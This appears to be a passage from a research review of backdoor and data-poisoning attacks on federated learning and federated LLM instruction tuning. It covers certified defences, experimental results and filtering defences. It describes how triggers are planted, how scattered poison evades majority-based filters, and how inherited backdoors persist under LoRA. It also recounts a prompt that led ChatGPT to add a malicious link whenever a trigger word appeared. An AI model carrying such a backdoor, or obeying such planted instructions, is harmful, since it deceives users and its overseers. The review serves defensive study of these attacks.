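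A model can learn something useful about digits from two clients' data, but harder tasks need larger groups. The experiment on small colour photographs used 100 clients in 20 groups, so even a unanimous vote can't certify against more than ten bad clients. More groups let the certificate cover more bad clients but leave each model with less data, which lowers accuracy when there is no attack.

Training several models doesn't have to mean more work for the clients, because each client joins only one group. In the digit experiment, a group's model needed fewer than 100 rounds, while a single model for all clients needed about 1,000. But the server has to store every model and run all of them on each input. With LoRA, the models could share the frozen weights and differ only in the small added matrices, which would take much less storage.

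Voting also works with secure aggregation if each group uses plain averaging, since the server needs only the sum of a group's updates. A sum over two clients doesn't hide much, though, so strong privacy requires larger groups.

All these certificates cover a choice from a fixed list of labels. A language model's answer is a series of such choices, and the *FLCert* experiments included next-word prediction on Reddit posts. If the ensemble voted on every word and always took the winner, the certificate for a whole answer would be the lowest $m^*$ among its words, so one close vote would leave the answer with no protection from that word on.

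### Clipping, noise and smoothing in CRFL

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, certify a single federated model. The method makes it hard for small changes in the training data to change the model's predictions:

1. In each round, the server averages the updates and shrinks the weights of the whole model if their length exceeds a threshold.
2. It adds random Gaussian noise to the weights and sends the result to the clients. It skips this step in the last round.
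3. After training, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model, which vote on each input.

If poisoning moves the final weights only a little compared with the noise, the noisy copies of the poisoned model are distributed much like those of the clean one, so a clear majority vote among the copies stays the same.

The certificate is a radius, the largest change to a training sample that the prediction can withstand. For a visible trigger, this means how strongly the trigger alters the picture. If all clients have equal weight and train alike, the radius is proportional to

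$$\frac{\sigma\, g}{\rho\, r\, \gamma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the amount of training noise, $g$ grows with the lead of the winning label, $\rho$ is the affected share, $r$ is the poison ratio and $\gamma$ is the factor by which bad clients enlarge their updates. An affected client doesn't enlarge its update, so $\gamma = 1$. The denominator is then $\rho r$, the poisoned share of all the data. One client with 100 poisoned samples gives the same radius as ten clients with ten each, which makes this certificate unusually well suited to scattered poison.

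Its other assumptions fit less well. The proof assumes that bad clients attack in only one round and then train on clean data, but affected clients train on the poisoned samples every time they take part. Xie and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis for each attack, but repeated attacks would weaken the guarantee. They also assume a convex loss, and their experiments use logistic regression, a far simpler model than a neural network. The constant behind the certified radii in those experiments covers changes to the input but not to the label, and a backdoor attacker usually changes both. For a trigger such as a word or a writing style, it isn't clear how to measure the size of the change.

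Cao and colleagues object that a malicious client can change its data by any amount, so they give CRFL a certified accuracy of zero as soon as one client is malicious. This is fair for malicious clients. For affected clients, a limit on the poison ratio may be realistic, but nobody knows the trigger's size in advance.

More noise gives a larger radius but makes the model less accurate. Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, tested CRFL against a strong attack by malicious clients. The noise that stopped the attack in most rounds also reduced the model's accuracy on the main task by nearly half, compared with plain averaging. Affected clients can't tailor their updates as malicious clients can, so less noise might be enough against them.

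### Counting samples in a central dataset

If one party holds all the training data, it can partition the samples instead of the clients. Deep Partition Aggregation (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses a hash of each sample to assign it to a partition, trains a separate model on each partition, and takes a vote over the models' predictions. Adding or removing a sample changes only one partition and so at most one vote. Altering a sample counts as removing one and adding another.

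For at least half of the test images, the certificate covered more than 500 added samples on handwritten digits but only nine on small colour photographs. To certify 500 added samples, the winning class must lead by at least 1,000 votes, which requires at least 1,000 models, each trained on no more than 60 of the 60,000 digits. Photographs are much harder to learn from so few examples.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later obtained larger certificates from the same data by using each sample in several models, according to a fixed pattern. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that if its conjecture is true and the individual models learn from as few samples as possible, partitioning is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

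Cao and colleagues reject sample counts for federated learning because one malicious client can poison any number of its samples. This objection doesn't apply to an honest client that holds some bad data. Honest clients could also do the partitioning. Each would hash its samples with the same function, and the federation would train one model per partition on the matching samples from every client.

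This would also help when clients download the same dataset, because identical copies of a poisoned sample have the same hash and would all go to the same model, so they would count only once. In the example with 25 clients, the certificate would have to cover 250 samples, not 6,250. A client that reformatted its copies would undo this, because their hashes would change. Covering 250 samples still takes a lead of 500 votes and therefore at least 500 models. If every client holds 10,000 samples, each model gets 500 on average, about 20 from each client. That might be enough for a simple classification task, but probably not for general instruction tuning.

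### Certificates from differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect the result of a computation. A randomised training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $E$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in E] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in E] + \delta$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means strong privacy. In the pure form, $\delta$ is zero, and one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$.

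*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses this limit to certify predictions. The "record" can be a client's whole dataset or a single sample. For client-level privacy, the server clips each client's update and adds noise to the sum. For sample-level privacy, each client clips the gradient of every sample and adds noise during its own training. Affected clients are honest and follow this procedure, but a malicious client could skip it.

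The certificate follows in a few steps. Let $F_A$ be the model's average confidence in its top label, taken over the randomness of training, and $F_B$ its average confidence in the runner-up. Changing $k$ records can multiply or divide each of them by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. In the worst case, $F_A$ falls to $e^{-k\varepsilon}F_A$ while $F_B$ rises to $e^{k\varepsilon}F_B$. The top label is therefore safe if

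$$F_A > e^{2k\varepsilon} F_B$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this gives the following requirements:

| Poisoned samples $k$ | Factor by which the top label must lead | Confidence needed if there are two labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 10 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 20 | 55 | 98.2% |
| 50 | 22,000 | 99.995% |
| 250 | about 5 × 10²¹ | practically 100% |

The certificate can cover ten poisoned samples if the model is fairly confident. To cover 250, the number of poisoned documents that sufficed to plant a backdoor in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, the average confidence in the second label would have to be below 2 × 10⁻²². Nobody could establish a value that small by repeating the training, and a model trained with noise is unlikely to be so certain.

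In practice the limit is even lower, because Gaussian noise gives differential privacy only with a $\delta$ above zero, which caps the certificate however confident the model is. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the formula from Xie and colleagues covers at most 46 records.

An $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 is also very strict. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used $\varepsilon = 1$ for sample-level privacy in a test on handwritten digits. At that value, a single poisoned sample requires a lead of 7.4. The paper also found that when malicious clients applied the privacy noise as the rules required, their backdoor became much weaker, but the noise hid their updates from client filters. The noise would probably hide affected clients' updates as well.

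Shared downloads also cause a problem for certificates that count samples, because the privacy analysis for several local training steps assumes that each sample belongs to only one client. If 25 clients hold the same poisoned document, replacing it changes 25 samples. Certificates that count clients look better here, since 25 affected clients require a factor of $e^{5}$, about 148, however many samples are poisoned. But the noise then has to mask a client's entire dataset, so keeping $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 would usually reduce accuracy far more.

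Xie and colleagues found that stronger privacy didn't always improve these certificates, because too much noise also reduces the top label's lead. Moderately strong privacy worked best. When clients' data differed more, the models were less accurate, so the certificates covered fewer malicious clients.

They also prove a limit on how well a backdoor can work overall. Let $J$ be the model's expected loss on the attacker's task, for example on triggered inputs with the attacker's labels. A successful attack makes $J$ small. Under pure differential privacy, $k$ corrupt records can't reduce $J$ below $e^{-k\varepsilon}$ times its value after clean training. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ten records leave at least about 37% of the original loss, but for 250 records the factor is about 10⁻¹¹, which permits a practically perfect backdoor. Stronger privacy always improves this limit, unlike the certificate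 for single predictions.

### Could a certificate count sources?

The proof behind *FLCert* requires only that one fault can change at most one vote. Grouping clients by user ID ensures this for a bad client. The same argument would cover a bad source if all its data stayed in one group. This is an extrapolation from the proof, and Cao and colleagues did not test it.

If each client bought its data from only one vendor, the server could put all of a vendor's customers into the same group. A vote of 20 to 5 would then certify the prediction against up to seven bad vendors, however many clients each supplied.

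Grouping whole clients works poorly when they mix sources, as most do. A client that uses vendors A and B forces both into the same group. If another client uses B and C, C has to join that group too. If every client also uses Wikipedia, only one group is left. Each client would do better to sort its own samples by source and contribute to a separate model for each group of sources. This is the federated form of Deep Partition Aggregation, except that samples are partitioned by source instead of by hash. It works only if clients sort honestly, which clients affected by poisoned upstream data do.

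The main drawback would be lower accuracy. Hashing individual samples gives every model a random mixture of the data, whereas splitting by source gives the models different content. A model trained only on cardiology notes may guess when classifying a skin condition, and the more the votes scatter, the fewer poisoned sources the certificate can tolerate. The federation could reduce this problem by randomly assigning, say, 200 sources to 25 groups and training one model per group. Each source would still affect only one vote, so a 20 to 5 result would be certified against the poisoning of any seven sources.

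A dominant source is harder to deal with, because if one public dataset supplies most of the training data, one model gets that dataset and the other 24 share what is left. No certificate of this kind can avoid the loss, since an answer that stays the same whatever a source contains has to come from the other sources. A federation that depends on a dataset therefore can't be certified against it.

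Clients would also need to record where each sample originally came from, since datasets with different names often draw on the same web pages. If poor records spread samples from one origin across eight groups, that origin alone could overturn a vote of 20 to 5. So could a vendor that sold its data under eight names. User IDs don't have this weakness if the server controls registration, but no one controls registration for data vendors. Samples of unknown origin could all go into one group, where they would change at most one vote.

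Even perfect records of the clients' data would not cover the starting model. In federated instruction tuning, all 25 models would normally start from the same pre-trained model, and a backdoor in it could change every vote. To cover that case, the groups would need starting models trained on separate sources too, which few federations could afford.

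## Experiments with honest clients and scattered poisoned data

Proofs and certificates bound the damage that poisoned data can do, but experiments are needed to measure how much poisoned data a backdoor requires. Some experiments with malicious clients are also useful, because some of those clients do little more than train on poisoned data.

### Manipulated updates and poisoned data

The best-known comparison comes from Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*. Their attacker controls a few clients and uses a method they call model replacement. A malicious client trains a backdoored model $X$ that stays close to the current global model $G$. Instead of $X$, it then sends the server

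$$G + \gamma\,(X - G)$$

The factor $\gamma$, which was 100 in the experiments, offsets the averaging. If the other clients' updates roughly cancel out, the new global model is $X$.

They tried this on a next-word predictor for about 80,000 Reddit users, 100 of whom took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to finish a certain sentence with a chosen word. According to the paper's introduction, a 50% success rate took eight malicious participants with model replacement and 400 with poisoned data alone. The results section instead gives 0.01% and 2.5% of participants, which is 8 and 2,000. Poisoned data therefore needed either 50 or 250 times as many participants, depending on which figure is right. In a test with 100 participants and small colour photographs, an attacker with 1% of the participants did as well by model replacement as one with 20% did by poisoning data.

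Much of the gap comes from how rarely the server picks any one participant. In 100 rounds it makes 10,000 picks, so it picks one of the eight malicious participants about once. One scaled-up update can install the backdoor, which then fades slowly, but poisoned data alone had no effect when the malicious participant took part in only one round. Four hundred participants with poisoned data are picked about 50 times in 100 rounds, which gives them repeated chances to train the backdoor into the model.

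For someone who poisons a dataset that thousands of participants use, the difference between eight and 400 compromised participants hardly matters, since 400 is only 0.5% of this federation. However, each compromised participant in the test trained on 1,000 sentences altered for the backdoor, while a normal participant had 247 posts on average. The compromised participants apparently also made ten passes over this data at a low learning rate, instead of the usual two. An ordinary user with a few poisoned samples would normally push the model towards the backdoor much less.

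### More attackers or a divided trigger?

In later work, attackers often split the trigger among several malicious clients, so that each trained on one piece. Researchers reported that this made backdoors stronger and harder to detect. If so, someone poisoning several data sources could expect a better result from planting a different piece of the trigger in each source than from planting the whole trigger in every source.

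Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) reviewed this literature in *SoK* and found that none of the 19 studies they examined had compared a divided trigger with the same attackers all using the whole trigger. The studies usually compared the divided trigger with a single attacker, which is a flawed comparison because a single attacker contributes fewer poisoned updates.

They then ran the missing comparison on image classifiers, in 875 planned runs. One hundred clients had different mixes of images, and the server picked ten clients in each round. Going from one attacker to several raised the attack success rate in every repetition, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. Dividing the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points when the attackers' training time was tuned equally thoroughly for both versions.

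Whether dividing the trigger helped the attack depended on where the pieces were. On one network trained on small colour photographs, placing the pieces close together left the attack 9.6 points weaker than the whole trigger after 100 further clean rounds. Placing them in the four corners of the picture left it 16.6 points stronger. Nobody has run this comparison for words in a prompt, so it isn't clear what "far apart" would mean for a text trigger.

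The runs on handwritten digits and clothing pictures are the most relevant to poisoned sources. In these runs, the supposedly malicious clients did not enlarge their updates, and they made two passes over their data, like the other clients. They differed only in that 20 of the 64 samples in each of their batches carried the trigger, so they behaved like affected clients with a poison ratio of 31%. In the run that Lian and colleagues used for calibration, four such clients out of 100 were enough to reach a success rate of at least 90%. Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust each reduced it to below 3%, as one would expect with 96 clean clients.

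### Ten honest clients with poisoned instructions

In their February 2026 study of federated instruction tuning, Zhao and colleagues deliberately tested honest clients. They fine-tuned two language models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, across ten clients on questions and answers from TriviaQA or SimpleQuestions. In each of 100 rounds, every client trained rank-4 LoRA matrices for one pass over its own data. All clients' data followed the same distribution.

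One trigger was the ordinary word "Firstly", and the other was a nonsense string such as "tq", both inserted into the question. With 10% of the training data poisoned and spread over the clients, the results were as follows:

| Dataset | Trigger | Vicuna-7B: ASR | Vicuna-7B: clean accuracy | Llama-2-7B: ASR | Llama-2-7B: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | "Firstly" | 94.46% | 47.35% | 99.51% | 45.72% |
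| TriviaQA | Nonsense string | 95.10% | 46.79% | 98.21% | 44.40% |
| SimpleQuestions | "Firstly" | 98.47% | 30.49% | 95.16% | 30.19% |
| SimpleQuestions | Nonsense string | 98.06% | 30.87% | 92.79% | 29.95% |

So a backdoor can form and survive averaging without any malicious client. The ordinary word "Firstly" worked as well as the nonsense string "tq", which is a little surprising because Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors faded faster when the trigger was a common sentence. They suspected that honest participants' own text was overwriting the backdoors. But trivia questions hardly ever contain "Firstly", so in these datasets it is probably almost as rare as "tq". The backdoor might be harder to plant if clients' clean data often contained the word with normal answers.

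The attack also worked with much less poisoned data. Its success rate was above 70% with only 2% of each client's samples poisoned, and levelled off near 95% from 6% onwards. Repetition may have helped, because the clients trained on the same poisoned samples in each of the 100 rounds.

### More affected clients or more poison?

In another test, Zhao and colleagues kept the poison ratio of affected clients at 10% and raised the share of clients affected, ρ. The attack success rate rose from under 1% at ρ = 0.1 to over 60% at ρ = 0.4. They conclude that poisoned data in a modest fraction of clients is enough for a highly effective attack.

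This is true of the amounts tested, but the total amount of poison rose along with ρ. If one client in ten has 10% poisoned data, 1% of all the data is poisoned, and with four such clients the share is 4%. The test therefore can't show whether the attack grew stronger because more clients were affected or because there was more poison. Research on divided triggers had the same problem with the number of attackers.

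Together, the two tests indirectly suggest that the same amount of poison gives a higher success rate when it is scattered across clients. When every client has 2% poison, 2% of all the data is poisoned, and the success rate is above 70%. Two of the ten clients with 10% poison each would give the same total. The success rate in that case should lie between the rates for one such client (under 1%) and four (over 60%), so it is probably well below 70%. Arithmetic alone couldn't settle which placement helps the attacker more in the earlier example of 100 poisoned samples.

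One possible reason is that a client with many poisoned samples learns the backdoor partway through its own data, so the rest add little. Its update makes up only a tenth of the average. When the same samples are spread over ten clients, all ten updates move the model towards the backdoor.

Zhao and colleagues also searched, in steps of one percentage point, for the lowest poison ratio that gave a 60% success rate at each ρ. This ratio fell as ρ rose, which one would expect whether or not the placement of the poisoned samples matters. A cleaner experiment would fix their number and change only their placement.

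### The backdoor as a signal

To explain how scattered poison survives averaging, Zhao and colleagues borrow an idea from signal processing. Noise differs from client to client, so averaging reduces it. If the affected clients all push in the same direction, that push remains. They write the update of an affected client $k$ as

$$\Delta_k \approx (1-\lambda')\,\Delta_k^{\text{task}} + \lambda'\,\Delta_k^{\text{bd}} + \epsilon_k$$

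Here $\Delta_k^{\text{task}}$ is what the client learns from ordinary samples, $\Delta_k^{\text{bd}}$ is what it learns from poisoned ones, $\lambda'$ is the relative influence of the poison, and $\epsilon_k$ is noise.

To estimate the direction of the backdoor in a given round, they take the average update of the affected clients, subtract the average update of the clean clients, and scale the result to length 1:

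$$\hat v = \frac{\bar\Delta_{\text{aff}} - \bar\Delta_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \bar\Delta_{\text{aff}} - \bar\Delta_{\text{clean}} \rVert}$$

They then split the global update $\Delta$ into the part that lies along $\hat v$ and the rest. The backdoor signal-to-noise ratio (BSNR) compares the squared lengths of the two parts:

$$\text{BSNR} = \frac{\lVert \text{Proj}_{\hat v}(\Delta)\rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta - \text{Proj}_{\hat v}(\Delta)\rVert^2}$$

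For example, if the global model moves one unit along $\hat v$ and two units at right angles to it, the BSNR is 1/4. The movement at right angles, which the ratio treats as noise, is mostly the model's ordinary learning.

During training, the BSNR first rises quickly, because the model gets the triggered samples wrong and their gradients are large. It peaks when the model is learning the backdoor fastest, then falls slowly, because the model now gives the attacker's answer and these samples' gradients are small. A low BSNR late in training may therefore mean that the model has already learned the backdoor.

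After the peak, affected clients send nearly the same updates as clean ones, because all of them are mainly learning the ordinary task. If a server starts comparing clients' updates only late in training, its filter could find nothing odd even though the model is backdoored.

### Why the ratio peaks at half

Zhao and colleagues also measured how the highest BSNR during training depends on the share of affected clients, ρ. This maximum rose roughly linearly until about ρ = 0.5, then fell roughly linearly. BSNR peaked earlier in training when more clients were affected.

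Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall above 0.5 to a worse measurement, not a weaker backdoor. With few clean clients left, their average is a poor estimate of ordinary learning, so $\hat v$ is a poor estimate of the backdoor's direction.

A simple calculation supports the first part of this. Suppose every clean client sends $c$ and every affected client sends $c + d$, where $c$ and $d$ are equally long and at right angles. The global update is then $c + \rho d$, and the BSNR is $\rho^2$. It rises from 0.01 at ρ = 0.1 to 0.25 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.81 at ρ = 0.9, with no peak in the middle.

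Their explanation of the fall may be incomplete. Adding independent noise to each client's update in this example produces a peak at roughly ρ = 0.75 or above, so something else may shift the peak down to 0.5. With more affected clients, the model learns the backdoor sooner, while ordinary learning is still fast, and the larger ordinary updates would lower the ratio.

The BSNR is a diagnostic tool for experiments. A server can't use it to find a backdoor, because calculating it requires knowing which clients are affected. Researchers know this in a simulation because they placed the poison themselves. The ratio is also undefined when all the clients are affected, because there is no clean group to subtract. A popular poisoned dataset could easily affect every client, and Zhao and colleagues measured success rates of 93% to almost 100% in that case.

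### Krum, FreqFed and FoundationFL on either side of half

Zhao and colleagues then tested three of the defences described earlier while raising ρ. Krum and FreqFed kept the attack success rate close to zero as long as fewer than half of the clients were affected, but both stopped working above half. FoundationFL did worse. The attack success rate rose gradually even below ρ = 0.5, much as it did without any defence.

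At ρ = 0.1 this result is little evidence of how well Krum or FreqFed works, because the success rate was under 1% even without them. At ρ = 0.4 they reduced it from over 60% to almost zero. Krum worked here with four faulty clients out of ten, although its proof covers only three. Krum and FreqFed lowered clean accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points on average.

The median might explain why FoundationFL fails below half, since FoundationFL can use it to combine the client updates with its artificial ones. A median does little against small shifts when the clean clients' values vary by more than the shifts. Krum and FreqFed compare whole updates, or large parts of them, so many small shifts in the same direction can add up to a visible difference.

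The results fit the theory well, but the test favoured the defences. All the clients had the same kind of data, so the clean ones sent similar updates and the affected ones stood out. The similarity also kept the loss of accuracy low. Krum discards nine of ten updates, which does little harm when they are nearly interchangeable, but it would lose more accuracy with clients as different as a hospital and a bank. The threshold of one half is therefore probably the most that these defences can achieve, and they can't be relied on to reach it.

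### Tests with newer models and more varied clients

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a reason for that caution in *FedGraph*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B with ten clients whose data differed, up to four of them malicious. FreqFed, which had worked well for Zhao and colleagues below one half, made little difference in most of the tests. In one test, the backdoor was meant to make Llama-2 give negative answers when a trigger was present. Across five kinds of trigger, the success rate was 44% to 92% with plain averaging and 53% to 94% with FreqFed. Without the trigger, the rate was below 6%.

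The clients in these tests were malicious and enlarged their updates by a factor of 1.2, so the results don't apply directly to affected clients. But enlarging an update should, if anything, make it easier to detect, so the difference between the clients' data is a more likely reason for the failure, although the attacks and training schedule also differed.

*FedGraph* builds on the observation that malicious clients resemble one another more than honest ones do, because they share a goal. The server links clients with similar updates in a graph, groups them by their position in it, and excludes those outside the main group. In the tests on negative answers, this brought the attack's success rate below 4% for all three models. It was less effective in other tests, where up to 21% of harmful requests with a trigger still got through on Llama-2.

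Affected clients share a goal in the same sense, but if only a tenth of their data is poisoned, their updates may not be much more similar to one another than other clients' updates are. Chen and colleagues also require the main group to contain more than half of the clients and assume that it is benign, so *FedGraph* has the same weakness as other filters that trust the majority.

*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) tested a network without a server, in which sixteen organisations exchanged LoRA matrices with their neighbours and averaged what they received. One malicious organisation trained its matrices to make the model refuse any request that contained a trigger. Organisations that had never seen a poisoned sample picked up the behaviour and passed it on. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the worst-affected honest organisation's model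 refused up to 78% of requests with the trigger by the end, compared with about 5% when there was no attacker. The first twelve rounds looked almost normal, and then refusals rose steeply. Across two datasets and both Llama-2-7B-Chat and the newer Qwen3-8B, the models of the attacker's direct neighbours refused an average of 48% to 63% of requests with the trigger.

That is a lot for one bad participant out of 16. But the attacker discarded everything it received and kept sending a purely backdoored version, whereas an affected organisation would keep averaging its matrices with its neighbours'. Each organisation also averaged over only a few neighbours, so the attacker had a weight of more than one sixteenth in its neighbours' averages.

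In Biswas and colleagues' defence, each receiver tests a neighbour's matrices by giving the model an example of a refusal and measuring how readily the model copies it, and the receivers then vote. The defence reduced the attack's average success rate among the attacker's neighbours to at most 2.2%, but it requires an honest majority in every neighbourhood. A second test compares the neighbour's matrices with the receiver's own, which the receiver assumes are clean. This comparison could miss the backdoor if the neighbour and receiver have both trained on data from the same poisoned source.

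### How many affected clients does it take?

The experiments give very different answers, partly because the bad clients differ in what they do.

| Experiment | Bad clients | What they do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, word prediction | 400 or 2,000 of 80,000 | Train hard on altered text | 50% |
| Lian and colleagues, digits and clothing | 4 of 100 | Train normally, 31% poison | At least 90% |
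| Zhao and colleagues, question answering | 1 of 10 | Train normally, 10% poison | Under 1% |
| Zhao and colleagues, question answering | 4 of 10 | Train normally, 10% poison | Over 60% |
| Zhao and colleagues, question answering | 10 of 10 | Train normally, 2% poison | Over 70% |
| Biswas and colleagues, refusals | 1 of 16 | Sends only backdoored matrices | Up to 78% at one honest participant |

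In the second and third rows, if clients hold equal amounts of data, poison makes up 1.25% of all the data when four clients out of 100 have 31% poison, and 1% when one out of ten has 10%. These amounts are almost the same, but one backdoor worked nearly every time and the other hardly ever. A small patch in a picture of a digit is probably much easier to learn than an extra sentence after an answer, and the image models were small networks that the researchers trained in full. A federation therefore can't use either the share of affected clients or the total amount of poison to determine whether it is safe.

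The half-way mark is the point at which defences that rely on a majority can fail. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, when no defence was used, the backdoor was already working well below that mark.

### How far the results of Zhao and colleagues reach

In an example that Zhao and colleagues call a "real case", a user tells ChatGPT that they are playing a game in which it should add a malicious link to its answer whenever a question contains a word like "Firstly". The user then asks, "Firstly, how much does the sun weigh?", and ChatGPT answers correctly and adds the link. ChatGPT was following an instruction in its prompt. Nobody had trained it on poisoned data, and a user who hadn't given the instruction would have got a normal answer.

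The example shows how an attacker could produce poisoned samples through a chat service that saves conversations for training. But a saved conversation would include the rules of the game, and a model trained on all of it might only learn to follow such rules. The conversation would become a backdoor sample if the company split it into separate questions and answers. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

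Their training experiments are much stronger evidence, but they cover a narrow range of conditions. The models, Llama-2 and Vicuna, both date from 2023. All the clients' data came from the same distribution, and ten clients is few even for a federation of companies. The paper gives one figure for each setting and doesn't show how much it would vary between runs. The learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵, is also low for training with LoRA. Given what Souly and colleagues found about learning rates, one affected client in ten might do more damage at a higher rate.

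No independent group appears to have repeated the experiments yet. Zhao and colleagues repeated their own in *ProtegoFed*, again raising the poison ratio and the share of clients affected. The attack success rate again climbed quickly, but backdoor behaviour only began to appear at a poison ratio of about 2% and became pronounced at around 10%. Their other study reported a 70% success rate at 2%, so the amount of poison needed seems to depend on the setup. *ProtegoFed* also lists newer models, including Llama-3.2 and Gemma-2. Defences that compare clients mostly failed in its tests where all 25 clients held poison.

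## Experiments with a poisoned generator or shared public data

When clients have little data, or their data differ widely, a server can improve the starting model by first training it on artificial samples generated by a large pre-trained model. An attacker outside the federation can exploit this by tampering with the generator. Every client then begins the first round with a backdoored model, even if its own records are clean.

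### Pre-training on a compromised model's samples

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this route in *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning*. The data takes the following path:

1. The compromised generator produces 10,000 samples for a task. Some contain the trigger and have the attacker's label.
2. The server trains a small model on all of them and sends it to the clients.
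3. The clients train it on their own clean data for 50 rounds, and the server averages their models with FedAvg.

GPT-4 generated the texts and DALL-E generated the images. The tasks were to classify film reviews as positive or negative, news items into four topics, and small photographs into ten classes. The clients trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on the texts and ResNet-18, an image network, on the photographs. The triggers were the string "cf", the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" and a tennis ball next to a dog. The paper states that 20% of the synthetic data was poisoned, but the generation instructions in its appendix specify 10%.

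For comparison, Li and colleagues also started from a clean model and poisoned the data of one client. With similar data at every client, they got these results:

| Task | Clients | ASR, no attack | ASR, one poisoned client | ASR, poisoned generator | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, poisoned generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100 | 22.3% | 65.8% | 99.8% | 89.9% | 89.3% |
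| Film reviews | 10 | 42.1% | 100% | 99.8% | 90.7% | 90.3% |
| News | 100 | 1.2% | 7.5% | 93.8% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| News | 10 | 0.7% | 98.9% | 95.6% | 92.8% | 92.7% |
| Photographs | 100 | 8.1% | 6.0% | 74.4% | 69.0% | 65.2% |

Poisoning the generator made the biggest difference in the large federation, where the server picked only 15 of the 100 clients per round and often missed the poisoned one. With ten clients and text, one poisoned client worked just as well as the poisoned generator. The film-review figures overstate the attack's effect a little, because a model trained without any poison already gave the attacker's label on up to 42% of inputs with the trigger.

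Li and colleagues argued that defences against malicious clients would miss this backdoor, but in this first study they ran only plain averaging.

### Why the clients' updates look normal

The earlier linear model shows why their argument is right. Its score is $s = w\,x + v\,t$, where $t$ is 1 if the trigger is present, and the backdoored version has $w = 1$ and $v = 2$. Suppose the server sends out this version and ten clients train it on clean data. Their samples all have $t = 0$, so the gradient for $v$ is zero and every client sends a change of 0 for $v$. The mean, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all return 0 for $v$, so it stays at 2 and the attack success rate stays at 100%.

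All the clients here are honest and agree perfectly, so the $(f,\kappa)$-robustness guarantee holds exactly. But it covers only the clients' change to the model, and the backdoor was there before they changed anything.

In a real network, clean training may weaken the backdoor somewhat. Comparing clients' updates could then do harm. If one client's data happened to include the trigger with correct labels, its update would weaken the backdoor more than the others would, and a filter might exclude it as an outlier.

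### What decides whether clean training erases the backdoor

In the first study's text experiments, the attack success rate fell only slightly over 50 rounds. Li and colleagues suggest that a well-prepared starting model needs few rounds to converge, which leaves the backdoor little time to fade. But in a later study by the same group, *Foundation Models in Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and Wang, 2024), the attack success rate gradually fell to about 10%. In that study, ten clients used only clean data to train an image classifier whose starting model had been trained on poisoned data.

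The two studies used different triggers and tasks, so it's hard to say which difference mattered most. The amount of clean training probably contributed, because each client has far more data when there are ten clients than when there are a hundred, and the later study also gave clients more local training per round.

How long a backdoor lasts also depends on how often the trigger occurs in clean data. In the linear model, clean data without the trigger never changes $v$. If training includes the penalty $0.005\,v^2$ and takes steps of size 0.1, $v$ shrinks by 0.1% per step, and the backdoor stops working after about 690 steps. If there is no penalty but 1% of clean samples contain the trigger, all with $x=-1$ and the correct label, the backdoor stops working after about 350 steps.

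Erasure also depends on which weights the clients train. In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) compared full fine-tuning with methods that train only a few parameters, such as LoRA. They backdoored language models and then trained them on clean film reviews, centrally rather than in a federation. On LLaMA, with a sentence as the trigger, full fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate to 14%, while LoRA left it near 100%. On BERT, an older model, with a rare word as the trigger, the rate was 78% after full fine-tuning and 99.7% after LoRA, so even training all the weights doesn't reliably remove a backdoor.

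This is a problem for federated instruction tuning, where clients usually freeze the original weights. A backdoor in those weights remains active unless the small added matrices learn to counteract it, and clean data provides little training signal for that. Li's group used small models without LoRA, so their experiments may understate how long an inherited backdoor would last in a large language model.

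Freezing also makes it harder for a client to plant a new backdoor. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), clients trained only the last part of a classifier on top of a fixed network. In one setting, the attack success rate had reached only 31% after 50 rounds, although it was still rising slowly. However, if the frozen model is already poisoned, freezing makes its backdoor hard to remove.

Clean data from the task the attacker targeted can help preserve a backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoor built to survive further training. When the researchers fully fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics and programming, the attack success rate fell to 67%. When they mixed in clean film reviews from the task the backdoor targeted, the rate went back to 100%. Clean accuracy on film reviews rose from 81% to 88%. Federated clients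 usually train on the task the starting model was prepared for, so their data may well have the same effect.

A server could instead train a fresh model to imitate the suspect one on clean inputs, a method called distillation. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) reports that ordinary backdoors rely on parts of the network that clean images rarely activate. This would explain why they can survive fine-tuning, which tends to leave those parts largely unchanged. It would also explain why they often disappear in distillation, since the new model is trained only on the old one's responses to clean images. But the paper also constructs backdoors in parts that clean images regularly activate, and distillation on clean data then transfers them to the new model.

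### Federated distillation

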